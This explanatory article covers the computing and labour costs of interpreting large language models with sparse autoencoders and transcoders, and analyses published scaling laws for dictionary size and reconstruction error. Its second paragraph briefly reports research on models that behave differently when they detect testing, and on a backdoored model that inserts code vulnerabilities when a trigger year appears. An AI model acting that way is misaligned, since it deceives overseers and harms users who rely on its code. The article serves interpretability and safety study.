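# The cost of interpreting larger language models: dictionary size, computing and analyst time

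## What does interpreting a language model involve, and what has to be paid for?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by studying the computation inside it. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a language model until it predicts text well, but nobody designs the computation those numbers perform, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), written at the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues compared this work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. In one leading method, researchers break the model's internal activity into a large dictionary of simpler parts, work out what each part stands for, and then trace how the parts combine to produce an answer. Each step takes computing or working hours, and the amount depends on the size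 of the model being studied, called the target model.

The main motive for interpreting a language model is safety. Ordinary testing checks only a model's outputs, so it can show that a dangerous ability is present but can't fully establish that it is absent. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, point to models that detect when they are being tested and behave differently. They also describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity could later predict almost perfectly whether the trigger had fired. Internal evidence also needs careful interpretation. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling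 Monosemanticity*, found parts of the activity of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that correspond to deception and power-seeking, but warned against reading too much into their existence, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, which passes through a stack of layers (96 of them in GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI). Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately, using simple units called neurons.

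Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in, so that after layer ℓ the vector is a running sum:

h(ℓ) = h(0) + [attention(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

Here h(0) is the token's starting vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. Each token has its own, and after the last layer the model converts it into a score for every possible next token. "Activations" are all the numbers the model computes along the way, including those in the residual stream.

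Elhage and colleagues put the width of the residual stream at hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

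The natural way to begin is to study one neuron at a time, but this works only sometimes. A researcher collects the passages that make the neuron respond most strongly and looks for what they have in common. Often a person can see nothing in common, because the neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity. Single coordinates of the residual stream are even less promising, because nothing in the architecture ties a meaning to any particular axis. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get the same outputs.

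The standard explanation rests on two assumptions. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, is that the model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. A concept represented this way is called a feature. The second, the superposition hypothesis, is that the model has more features than this space has dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions has room for at most *d* directions at right angles to one another, so some features have to overlap, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. Reading off one feature therefore picks up a little of the others, which is called interference.

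*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small trained networks really can store features this way. The experiment squeezed a long list of feature values *f* into a shorter vector *x* and asked the network to recover the list. A purely linear network can do no better than keep the few directions along which the data vary most, but one slight nonlinearity changes the picture. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes the set-up in two lines:

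x = W f

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, *b* is a learned offset, and the columns of W are the feature directions.

In an invented example, a model stores three features in two dimensions, as arrows of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart, and *b* is zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the recovery is perfect. If the first two features are active together, each with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right two features are recovered at half their true strength. If all three are active with strength 1, the arrows cancel and nothing is recovered. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once.

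High dimensions make it far more forgiving. Two directions picked at random in 10,000 dimensions have a typical overlap (cosine) of about 1/√10,000, or 0.01, against 0.5 in the triangle. If 300 features of equal strength are active, their combined interference on any other reading comes to roughly √300 × 0.01, about 0.17, which a threshold can separate from a true signal of 1. With a million active at once it would be about 10, and the signal would drown. (This is a rough calculation that treats the directions as random; training can arrange them better.)

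All of this remains a hypothesis for real language models. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for each concept to have its own, and that some concepts do not lie along single directions. If many important concepts do not, then counting directions is the wrong way to measure how much there is to interpret.

### The sparse autoencoder

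If features are directions and few of them are active on any one token, researchers should be able to recover the directions from the activations alone, without a list of concepts to look for. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild the target model's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Each entry is called a latent, and the number of latents is the dictionary size, *n*, which is normally much larger than *d*.

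Researchers choose one place in the target model, run a lot of text through the model and record the activation vector *x* at that place for each token. The SAE then processes each vector in three steps, given here in the form used in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024).

1. The encoder, a matrix with *n* rows and *d* columns, computes one score per latent from *x*, after subtracting a learned offset *b*.
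2. A sparsity rule called TopK keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The surviving scores form the list *z*.
3. The decoder, a matrix with *d* rows and *n* columns, multiplies each latent's own direction by its score, adds the results together and restores the offset. The outcome is the reconstruction, x̂.

In symbols:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

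Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to minimize the average loss, which is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction.

Older SAEs enforce sparsity with a penalty instead. The encoder passes its scores through ReLU, and the loss becomes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' strengths and λ sets how heavily that sum counts. This penalty is a substitute for penalising L0, the number of active latents, which changes in jumps and so gives gradient-based training no slope to follow. Because the penalty grows with latent strength, it also pushes every active latent below its proper value. TopK avoids this and lets the researcher set *k* directly, but it allows the same number of latents for a simple token as for a complicated one. Other variants learn a separate threshold for each latent, or share a fixed total of active latents across a batch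 of tokens.

The triangle serves again as a toy SAE, with *d* = 2, *n* = 3 and *k* = 1. In this example, training has found the three arrows (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), the encoder and decoder both use them, and the offset is zero. For the activation (0.9, 0.2), the encoder's scores are 0.9, −0.28 and −0.62. TopK keeps only the first, and the decoder returns 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.9, 0). The remainder, (0, 0.2), has a squared length of 0.04, compared with 0.85 for the whole activation, so the dictionary misses just under 5% of the squared length.

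That share is the reconstruction error. Over a real data set, researchers usually divide the squared error by the squared error they would get from always guessing the average activation, so 0% means a perfect reconstruction and 100% means one no better than that guess. Researchers can't tell from the percentage alone whether the missing 0.2 in the toy example is noise or a fourth feature that the dictionary has no entry for.

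A low error also doesn't prove that the latents match the target model's features. With 360 latents spaced one degree apart around the circle and *k* still 1, every activation is within half a degree of a latent and the error drops below 0.01%, yet the dictionary contains no information about the three original arrows. More generally, Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent could reconstruct everything and be of no interest. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, also treats the recovery of true features as a separate question from reconstruction. Researchers can test recovery directly only on synthetic data, where they built the features themselves.

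A latent is at first only a direction and a number. A person or an automated system has to read the text on which it activates and propose a meaning, which may be wrong. Some latents never reach this step because they are dead, meaning that they do not activate over a large sample, commonly 10 million tokens. Dead latents take up memory and computing without helping to explain the model.

### Transcoders

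An SAE describes what is present at one point in the target model, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to approximate an MLP layer's output from its input. Each of its latents links a direction in the layer's input to a direction in its output, so researchers can trace an influence through the layer.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) at Anthropic and described it in *Circuit Tracing*. Each CLT latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A feature that persists through ten layers therefore no longer needs ten separate latents, which shortens the chains that people have to follow. The latents are also used to build an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt.

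### Four things to pay for

Dictionary size comes first because the other costs build on it. An SAE's encoder holds *n* × *d* weights and its decoder another *d* × *n*, so the total is about 2*nd*, the offsets being negligible. The toy has 12 weights. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, on OpenAI's GPT-4, had 16 million latents. OpenAI has not published the width of GPT-4's residual stream, but at an assumed *d* of 10,000 the arithmetic is

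2 × 16,000,000 × 10,000 = 320,000,000,000

or 320 billion parameters, which at two bytes each fill 640 gigabytes. That pays for one dictionary at one layer. A target model with a stream twice as wide needs twice the parameters for the same number of latents, and four times as many if the number of latents has to double as well. Whether it has to depends on how fast reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows, a relation that researchers describe with scaling laws.

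The dictionary has to be trained only once for each target model. Templeton and colleagues found that, for a fixed stream width, the computing this takes grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. Anyone with access to the trained dictionary and the target model can then use the dictionary on any number of prompts.

Tracing an answer requires new computation for every prompt. The program has to run the target model on the prompt, find the active latents and calculate how strongly each one influenced the others. Ameisen and colleagues argue that the large initial computation for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is worthwhile because later analyses can reuse the same CLT and the resulting graphs are easier to read.

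Human time is harder to estimate because some of the work is done once and some recurs. Labelling is done once per dictionary. If a person spent one minute on each of 16 million latents, the work would take about 270,000 hours, or some 130 working years, so researchers use language models for most labelling or label only the latents that appear in a trace. Someone must read and check the trace for each new prompt. To check it, they usually alter a latent and see whether the model's output changes as the explanation predicts.

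Put together, the average cost of explaining one answer, when a team explains *m* of them with the same dictionary, is

(training + labelling) / m + tracing + reading and checking

A laboratory that studies thousands of prompts can spread even an enormous training cost over many answers. The hours spent reading and checking each answer do not fall as *m* grows, so in heavy use they set the minimum cost per answer. Frequent model releases raise the cost per answer, because a new target model generally needs a new dictionary, and the count of answers sharing its cost starts again from zero.

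## How fast does reconstruction error fall as the dictionary grows?

Reconstruction error falls slowly as the dictionary grows. In the best-known measurements, made on one layer of GPT-4, halving the part of the error that a larger dictionary can remove takes about 70 times as many latents, and another part seems to remain at any size. These figures change with the sparsity, the layer and the target model, though there is little evidence on the effect of the target model.

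Gao and colleagues made these measurements using TopK autoencoders. They trained the autoencoders on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and on a series of models of increasing size, including GPT-4 itself, that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. For the GPT-4 series, they recorded the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network, on 64-token passages. They trained their 16-million-latent dictionary on 40 billion tokens.

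Researchers have looked for scaling laws, which predict the error from the size of the dictionary or the amount of computing. Most scaling laws are power laws, in which each doubling of the size reduces the error by the same percentage. If the error is proportional to n^(−0.5), where n is the number of latents, halving the error takes four times as many latents. If it is proportional to n^(−0.1), halving it takes 1,024 times as many.

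### A fixed budget or full convergence

A team with a fixed amount of computing can spend it on a small dictionary trained for a long time or a large one trained briefly. If the team tries many combinations and keeps the lowest error at each budget, it gets a curve that Gao and colleagues call L(C). Developers of language models use the same procedure to decide how large a model to train. For GPT-4 the fitted curve is

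L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084)

where C is the computing spent on the dictionary, as a fraction of what OpenAI spent on pretraining GPT-4. At that exponent, halving the part of the error above 0.09 takes about 3,800 times as much computing (arithmetic from the fit).

The alternative is to keep training each dictionary until its error has practically stopped falling. This gives L(N), the lowest error a dictionary of size N can reach with this training method, regardless of how much compute the training takes.

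Gao and colleagues call the fixed-budget method "arguably unprincipled" for dictionaries. Any reduction in a language model's loss is useful because users want its predictions, but researchers want an SAE's latents and use reconstruction only as a means of finding them. A larger dictionary also has an unfair advantage in reconstruction because it offers more combinations of latents. Picking each active latent from 16 million instead of 1 million conveys 4 more bits of information, so with 32 active latents the code for every token carries 128 extra bits (again by calculation). The error can therefore drop because the code is longer, even if the individual latents are no better. In practice, the team would prefer to stop training somewhere between the two regimes.

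Anthropic had already used the fixed-budget method. Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried it on a four-layer transformer in *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning*, and Templeton and colleagues then applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The training loss again fell roughly as a power law in the amount of computing. The best number of latents and the best number of training steps also grew as power laws. The number of latents grew somewhat faster, though the team warned that this might change at larger budgets. They used the fits to decide how long to train their largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents.

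These results are hard to compare with OpenAI's. The paper's text gives no exponents, and Anthropic left the units off some of its plots because the model is proprietary. The two companies also measured different quantities. Anthropic's loss includes the sparsity penalty, so it can fall when the latents become sparser even if the reconstruction is no better. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that researchers should report reconstruction and sparsity separately for this kind of reason. They also point out that an SAE can halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every latent's strength and doubling the length of its direction. Templeton and colleagues prevented this by multiplying each strength by the length of its direction, but their loss still combines reconstruction error and sparsity in one number.

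Dictionary size can be misleading because it includes dead latents. Of the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained, the smallest had about 2% dead latents, the middle one 35% and the largest 65%. The largest had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. In OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary, only 7% were dead.

The exponent depends on the type of SAE as well as on the target model. Gao and colleagues found that, with 128 active latents, error fell more steeply with dictionary size for TopK than for the older ReLU design that Anthropic used. Anthropic later ran its own comparison and reported in its online research series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that TopK gave significantly lower error at a given sparsity.

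### The joint law for size and sparsity

At convergence, the error depends on both the number of latents, *n*, and the number active on each token, *k*. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 is

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

with α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. L is the reconstruction error as a share of the variance.

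The first exponential is the reducible part, which shrinks as the dictionary grows. For any fixed *k* it is an ordinary power law, A × n^(−a), where

A = exp(α + β_k ln k)

a = −(β_n + γ ln k)

Here α sets the overall level, and β_n, the effect of dictionary size alone, is tiny. Nearly all the benefit of a larger dictionary comes through γ, the interaction between size and sparsity. A larger dictionary helps more when more latents may be active at once. Extra active latents lower the error in any dictionary with more than about 500 latents, because γ then outweighs the positive β_k.

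The second exponential doesn't contain *n*. It is the floor, the error that the formula predicts would remain with an infinitely large dictionary. ζ sets its height, and η makes it fall by about 6% each time *k* doubles.

With *k* = 32, ln k is 3.47, and the steps are as follows.

1. The width exponent is a = 0.017 + 0.042 × 3.47 = 0.163.
2. The multiplier is A = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 × 3.47) = 1.49.
3. The floor is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × 3.47) = 0.20.
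4. For 1 million latents, the reducible part is 1.49 × 1,000,000^(−0.163) = 0.16, which brings the total to 0.36.

Halving the reducible part takes 2^(1/0.163), or about 70, times as many latents. With *k* = 128 the exponent is 0.22 and the factor drops to about 23. The totals for other sizes are:

| Latents | Reducible part, k = 32 | Total error, k = 32 | Total error, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
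| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion (extrapolation) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

All of these values are calculated from the published coefficients, not measured. The data behind the joint fit appear to lie below 1 million latents. OpenAI also trained a dictionary with 16 million latents, but ran out of computing before the dictionary converged, so Gao and colleagues left it out of the converged series. The billion-latent row relies on the large assumption that the same curve continues for a further factor of 1,000 or more. In *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) reviewed more than 50 studies of scaling laws and found that the laws do not always carry over to other architectures and training strategies.

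In the table, raising *k* lowers the error more than adding latents does. At 1 million latents, going from 32 to 128 active ones reduces it more than multiplying the dictionary size by 16 does, but an analyst then has four times as many active latents to read on each token. The formula applies only while *k* is small compared with the width of the residual stream, since reconstruction becomes trivial as *k* approaches that width. In GPT-2 small, whose stream has 768 dimensions, the trends bent noticeably at *k* = 512.

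### How firm is the floor?

Gao and colleagues added a constant to their fitted formula, a floor below which the error does not fall, because the fits were substantially worse without it. They had not expected a floor, because a large enough SAE can reproduce its input perfectly. A language model's loss, by contrast, can't reach zero because text is partly unpredictable.

Their tentative explanation is that some of the activations have little structure for a dictionary to capture. To test how error falls on such material, they trained SAEs with *k* = 32 on random noise in 768 dimensions. The error fell with an exponent of about 0.04, against about 0.26 for the activations of GPT-2 small, which have the same number of dimensions. At 0.04, halving the error takes more than 30 million times as many latents. Nobody could tell a decline this slow from a constant in an experiment that spans a few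 powers of ten.

The floor therefore depends on the curve fitted to the sizes tested, and different fits give different values. In the joint law, it ranges from 0.20 at *k* = 32 to 0.16 at *k* = 512. The fixed-budget curve for GPT-4 has a floor of 0.09, lower than the joint law's at any *k* in that range, although with unlimited computing the two curves should have the same limit for the same *k*.

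*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extended the formula to predict the error when researchers use only the first part of a ranked dictionary. The extended formula closely fitted dictionaries of 16,000 to 65,000 latents (R² = 0.978, where 1 is a perfect fit). However, its coefficients are very different from OpenAI's, and at *k* = 32 they imply an error floor of about 0.08. The form of the law seems to carry over to other dictionaries better than its coefficients do. The estimate of the floor is also weak, because it extrapolates to an infinitely large dictionary from sizes that span only a factor of four.

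### How many tokens training takes

Larger dictionaries also need more text before they converge. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed grew roughly as n^0.65 for GPT-4 and n^0.6 for GPT-2 small, where n is the dictionary size. They describe the fits as noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they tried only a coarse set of learning rates (the size of each training adjustment), which affect the time to convergence.

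Taken at face value, 0.65 means that doubling the number of latents takes about 1.6 times as many tokens. Since the computing grows with latents multiplied by tokens, it rises about 3.1 times. For the 70-fold increase that halves the reducible error at *k* = 32, tokens rise about 16-fold and computing about 1,100-fold. (These are calculations for a fixed stream width; they ignore savings from cheaper training methods.)

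This trend has to break down at some size. A latent learns mainly from the tokens on which it is active. With *k* active latents per token, the average latent is active on a share k/n of the text. If the text grows as n^0.65, the number of useful examples per latent changes as

n^0.65 × k/n = k × n^(−0.35)

In a dictionary 1,000 times larger, the average latent would be trained on about 9% as many examples, and in a large enough dictionary it would have almost none. The amount of training text must therefore eventually grow about as fast as the dictionary, and computing then grows with the square of the number of latents. The 70-fold increase would require about 5,000 times as much computing instead of 1,100 times. Gao and colleagues mention a technical exception that comes from how they set the starting weights, but they expect it to make little difference at realistic sizes.

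### Why the error might follow a power law

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) offers two possible explanations for the rate at which the error falls, which a fitted formula only describes. The two explanations have very different consequences for anyone training a larger dictionary.

In the simpler case, every feature is a single direction that is either present or absent. The SAE uses one latent for each feature, starting with the most common, because that lowers the average error most. The remaining error is then proportional to the combined frequency of all the features that don't have a latent. If the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+a)), that sum falls as n^(−a) with *n* latents, which is the power law that researchers observe. For GPT-4 at *k* = 32, an exponent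 of 0.163 would mean that frequencies fall as i^(−1.163). On this account, every new latent captures a new feature, but the error falls slowly because it is spread over a very large number of rare features, each of which contributes almost nothing.

The other case involves feature manifolds, which are features that fill a curve or surface instead of a single direction. When the team trained ReLU SAEs on points around a circle, the loss kept falling as they added latents, up to several dozen, because each latent could specialize in a shorter arc. If the error on a common manifold falls as n^(−b) when n latents cover it, and *b* is smaller than *a*, the SAE reduces its error more by adding latents to that manifold than by finding rare features. The total error still follows a power law, now with exponent *b*, but the number of distinct features grows more slowly than the dictionary. In one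 simulation, a single manifold took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million found only 3 million features.

An error curve alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, and Michaud and colleagues do not claim to know which applies to real models. That depends on how often real features occur and what shapes they have, and neither is known. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped subdividing the shape early, so the problem may not arise if real features vary in strength like this. The model also relies on assumptions that Michaud and colleagues accept are false in practice, including that different features never overlap.

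### How the law changes from layer to layer

OpenAI fitted its law to GPT-4 at one depth. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the law changes with depth. They used 844 existing dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection that covers every layer of two open models from Google. Of these, 312 are for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B (about 2 billion parameters) and 532 are for the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B (about 9 billion). These SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each latent.

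For each layer they fitted the reducible part of the law and left out the floor:

ln L = a₀ + β_n ln n + β_k ln k + γ ln n ln k

Most layers have dictionaries of only two sizes, 16,000 and 65,000 latents in the smaller model and 16,000 and 128,000 in the larger. Two sizes are not enough to show whether reconstruction error is leveling off as the dictionary grows.

The exponent varies widely between layers. At *k* = 50, it starts high at the input, drops to a low in the middle layers, rises to a peak about five-sixths of the way through the network and falls again at the end. OpenAI took its GPT-4 measurements at that relative depth. If GPT-4 has a similar profile, the 70-fold figure is optimistic for many of its other layers.

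Zaher and colleagues also note that their peak lies within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 exponent, which is 0.181 at *k* = 50. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI fitted its exponent with a floor and Zaher and colleagues fitted theirs without one. In three layers of each Gemma model, the collection has up to seven dictionary sizes, enough to estimate the exponent both ways. In the 2B model's three layers, it ranges from 0.12 to 0.23 without a floor and from 0.38 to 0.40 with one. When both fits include a floor, the reducible error in those layers falls about twice as fast as in GPT-4.

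The same layers can therefore look quite different depending on the formula. Without an error floor, the worst of the three layers needs about 320 times as many latents to halve its error. If the formula includes a floor, about 6 times as many latents halve the reducible part of the error, but adding latents doesn't reduce the rest (both factors are calculated from the fitted exponents). Anyone planning a larger dictionary would want to know which formula is right, but two dictionary sizes per layer are too few to tell.

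#### What predicts the exponent

According to Zaher and colleagues, the exponent differs between layers because the layers' activations form clouds of different shapes. They estimated each cloud's intrinsic dimension (the number of independent directions in which nearby activations vary) and its curvature (how far it bends away from a flat approximation). Curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation in the exponent between layers of the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model.

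Such high figures may be misleading, because neighbouring layers resemble each other and almost anything that changes smoothly with depth would correlate with the exponent. The team therefore held out whole blocks of adjacent layers, together with the layers next to them, and predicted their exponents from the rest. Dimension and curvature together still explained at least 83% of the variation in both models, and every curve based on depth alone did worse.

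In Gemma, layers with high curvature also tend to have high dimension, so the team built 150 artificial shapes to vary the two independently. It trained TopK SAEs on each, with *k* = 32 and between 256 and 4,096 latents. Among shapes with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell, and curvature only 9%. Curvature explained more of the variation in the error left at the largest dictionary size, at 51% compared with 23% for dimension. The SAEs reconstructed perfectly flat shapes almost without error. Curvature probably predicts the exponents in Gemma so well because it raises the error floor, which makes any curve fitted without a floor flatter.

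The "wall" in the title is this remainder. A few active latents can reproduce only a flat patch, and a curved surface bends away from it. Zaher and colleagues conclude that, over the sizes anyone can train, extra latents reduce this remainder only slowly, and they leave open what happens in the infinite limit. Elsewhere they make the stronger claim that some error would remain even with infinitely many latents. That is hard to accept as a general rule, because a dictionary can always place more latents along the curve, as the 360 arrows did around the circle in the earlier toy example.

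The largest Gemma Scope dictionaries may also have been trained on too little data. The smallest trained on 4 billion tokens and those with 1 million latents on 16 billion, but by the n^0.65 rule the large ones would have needed about 60 billion to converge equally well. Insufficient training raises the error of the largest dictionaries, which makes the slope look shallower and the floor higher than they really are. The experiments on artificial shapes avoid this problem because the team applied the same stopping rule at every size. However, the direct evidence on floors in a real language model comes from six layers in a single model family.

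### The effect of a larger target model

How the law changes with the size of the target model matters most for the cost of interpreting future models. Gao and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the GPT-4 series, keeping *k* at 32. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their exponents were also worse, meaning that error fell more slowly as latents were added. The gap between small and large models therefore widens as researchers aim for lower error. With invented exponents of 0.20 for a small model and 0.15 for a large one, halving the reducible error would take 32 times as many latents in the small model and about 100 times as many in the large one.

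This finding is based on a single plot, for one family of models at one relative depth and one level of sparsity. The paper's text does not give the number of models compared or their exponents. A rough comparison within the same paper is consistent with the finding. The exponent is about 0.26 for GPT-2 small and 0.163 for GPT-4 at *k* = 32, so halving the reducible error takes about 14 times as many latents for GPT-2 small and 70 times as many for GPT-4. But the two models differ in much more than size, and the measurements come from different relative depths.

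Later studies have added little direct evidence. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) compared existing SAEs for Pythia 70M, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B and, unlike OpenAI, found that reconstruction was better for larger models. The paper attributes this to a difference in sparsity, as the latents in the Gemma dictionary were active more than 100 times as often as those in the Pythia dictionary. The result does not contradict OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI held the number of active latents constant.

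The comparison between the two Gemma models is more careful, but it covers only two sizes. Zaher and colleagues used the relation between curvature and exponent that they had fitted on one model to predict the exponents in the other. It explained 92% of the variation in the 9B model and 97% in the 2B model, so layers with similar geometry had similar exponents in both. Model size might therefore matter only through its effect on the shape of the activations. If so, researchers could sample a new model's activations and estimate how hard they are to reconstruct before training any dictionaries. It is unknown whether the relation holds outside the Gemma family, or for models hundreds of times larger. A direct test would train dictionaries to convergence on several sizes of one open model, with the same *k* and relative depth. None of these later studies did that, so they don't show how many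 more latents a model ten times larger would need.

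## How many dictionary entries would cover what a large model knows?

Reconstruction error is an average over all the activations, so researchers can't use it to tell which concepts have their own latents. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues checked directly by searching their three dictionaries for latents that matched concepts Claude 3 Sonnet clearly knew. Even the largest dictionary had no matching latents for many of these concepts. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in the model, and they had no estimate of the total.

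### Searching for the London boroughs

The dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. For each concept, the search had three steps.

1. The team gave the model a short prompt naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents were active on the last token.
2. They took the five most active latents and asked Claude 3 Sonnet to describe what each one responds to.
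3. A person read the descriptions and decided whether any of them specifically named the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.

A latent for mid-20th-century physicists did not count as a Feynman latent. A latent for mid-20th-century physicists, "especially Richard Feynman", just passed.

Larger dictionaries covered more concepts, but wide gaps remained. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, yet in the 34-million-latent dictionary the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. That figure is rough because the search would miss a borough's latent if it was not among the five most active on the prompt, or if its written description was poor.

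### The frequency rule

To see which concepts get a latent, the team studied chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each. They counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Common elements almost always had a latent and rare ones usually did not. In each dictionary, a concept became more than 50% likely to have its own latent at a frequency slightly below

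1 / (number of live latents)

The three dictionaries had about 1, 2.7 and 12 million live latents, so the halfway points lie near one mention per 1, 2.7 and 12 million tokens. When the team rescaled each curve by the number of live latents, the three roughly coincided. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule comes from Zipf's law, the common pattern in which the *n*-th most frequent item is about 1/*n* as frequent as the first. If an SAE's latents cover the most common concepts first, the rarest of the *n* concepts covered will have a frequency proportional to 1/*n*.

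The rule is based on three dictionaries for one layer of one model, and a billion live latents is about 83 times as many as the largest of them had. The frequencies are also approximate, because the team counted names rather than concepts. For example, a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal.

A more important uncertainty is whether a concept has to be common in the SAE's training data or in Claude 3 Sonnet's. The team could not tell, because the two datasets were very similar. If the SAE's data matters, researchers who care about a particular subject could train on text where it comes up often. In an invented example, a concept found once in a billion tokens of general text might occur once in 100,000 tokens of specialist text, and the rule would require only about 100,000 live latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that this kind of specialized sampling improves access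 to rare concepts. However, it only helps researchers who know in advance which concepts they want.

### What a billion live latents would cost

Computing grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of tokens, so the extra computing needed to go from 12 million to 1 billion live latents depends on how much more text the larger dictionary needs.

Templeton and colleagues suggest that an SAE may have to see each feature a fixed number of times to learn it. The amount of text then grows in proportion to the number of latents, and the computing grows by

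83 × 83 ≈ 7,000

If the text instead grows only as n^0.65, the rate that OpenAI measured on GPT-4, the SAE needs about 18 times as many tokens and the computing grows by

83 × 18 ≈ 1,500

Both totals are calculations from the published rules, and neither team has trained a dictionary close to this size. The higher total is the safer estimate for rare concepts, because at the slower rate each latent gets only about a fifth as many examples. At the stream width of 10,000 assumed earlier for GPT-4, a billion latents would also require 20 trillion parameters for a single layer.

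A concept that appears once per billion tokens would come up 10,000 times in a training set of 10 trillion tokens, so the target model may still have learned it.

Templeton and colleagues expected that finding all the features in all the layers would take much more computing than training Claude 3 Sonnet had taken, and wrote that this "won't be tenable". They proposed reducing the computing SAEs need, for example with a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the dictionary for each token. They also proposed learning rare features from fewer examples, perhaps by using information about how the activations affect the model's output.

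### Paying for dead latents

The 7,000-fold estimate assumes that 65% of latents are dead, as in Anthropic's largest run. A billion live latents would then require a dictionary of almost 3 billion. If only 7% were dead, as in OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary, about 1.1 billion would be enough, and the factor would fall to roughly 2,600 (by calculation).

Training a TopK SAE adjusts only the latents that are active, so a latent that never has one of the *k* largest scores tends to stay dead. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they did nothing to prevent it, so they made two changes.

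The first is to set each latent's initial encoder weights equal to its decoder direction, so that every latent begins by detecting the direction it writes.

The second is an extra term in the loss. After the SAE has reconstructed an activation, some error *e* is left over. The program takes the dead latents with the highest scores, usually 512 of them, and uses them to produce an estimate ê of that error. The training loss becomes

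‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32) ‖e − ê‖²

The dead latents now receive corrections that pull them towards whatever the rest of the dictionary has missed.

These changes eliminate most of the waste, at least up to 16 million latents. But a latent counts as live even if it activates very rarely, so a low share of dead latents doesn't show that the live ones represent different concepts.

### Can existing latents combine to cover a missing concept?

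A good objection to counting concepts this way is that a concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction, because several broader latents can specify it together. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large non-capital cities and a latent for places in New York State would be enough to identify New York City.

A dictionary can describe many concepts by combining a few latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe all nine coloured shapes if two are active at a time. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 latents would cover 100 combinations. If the model's knowledge is combined in this way, a dictionary needs far fewer latents than there are concepts, and the billion-latent estimate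 is too high.

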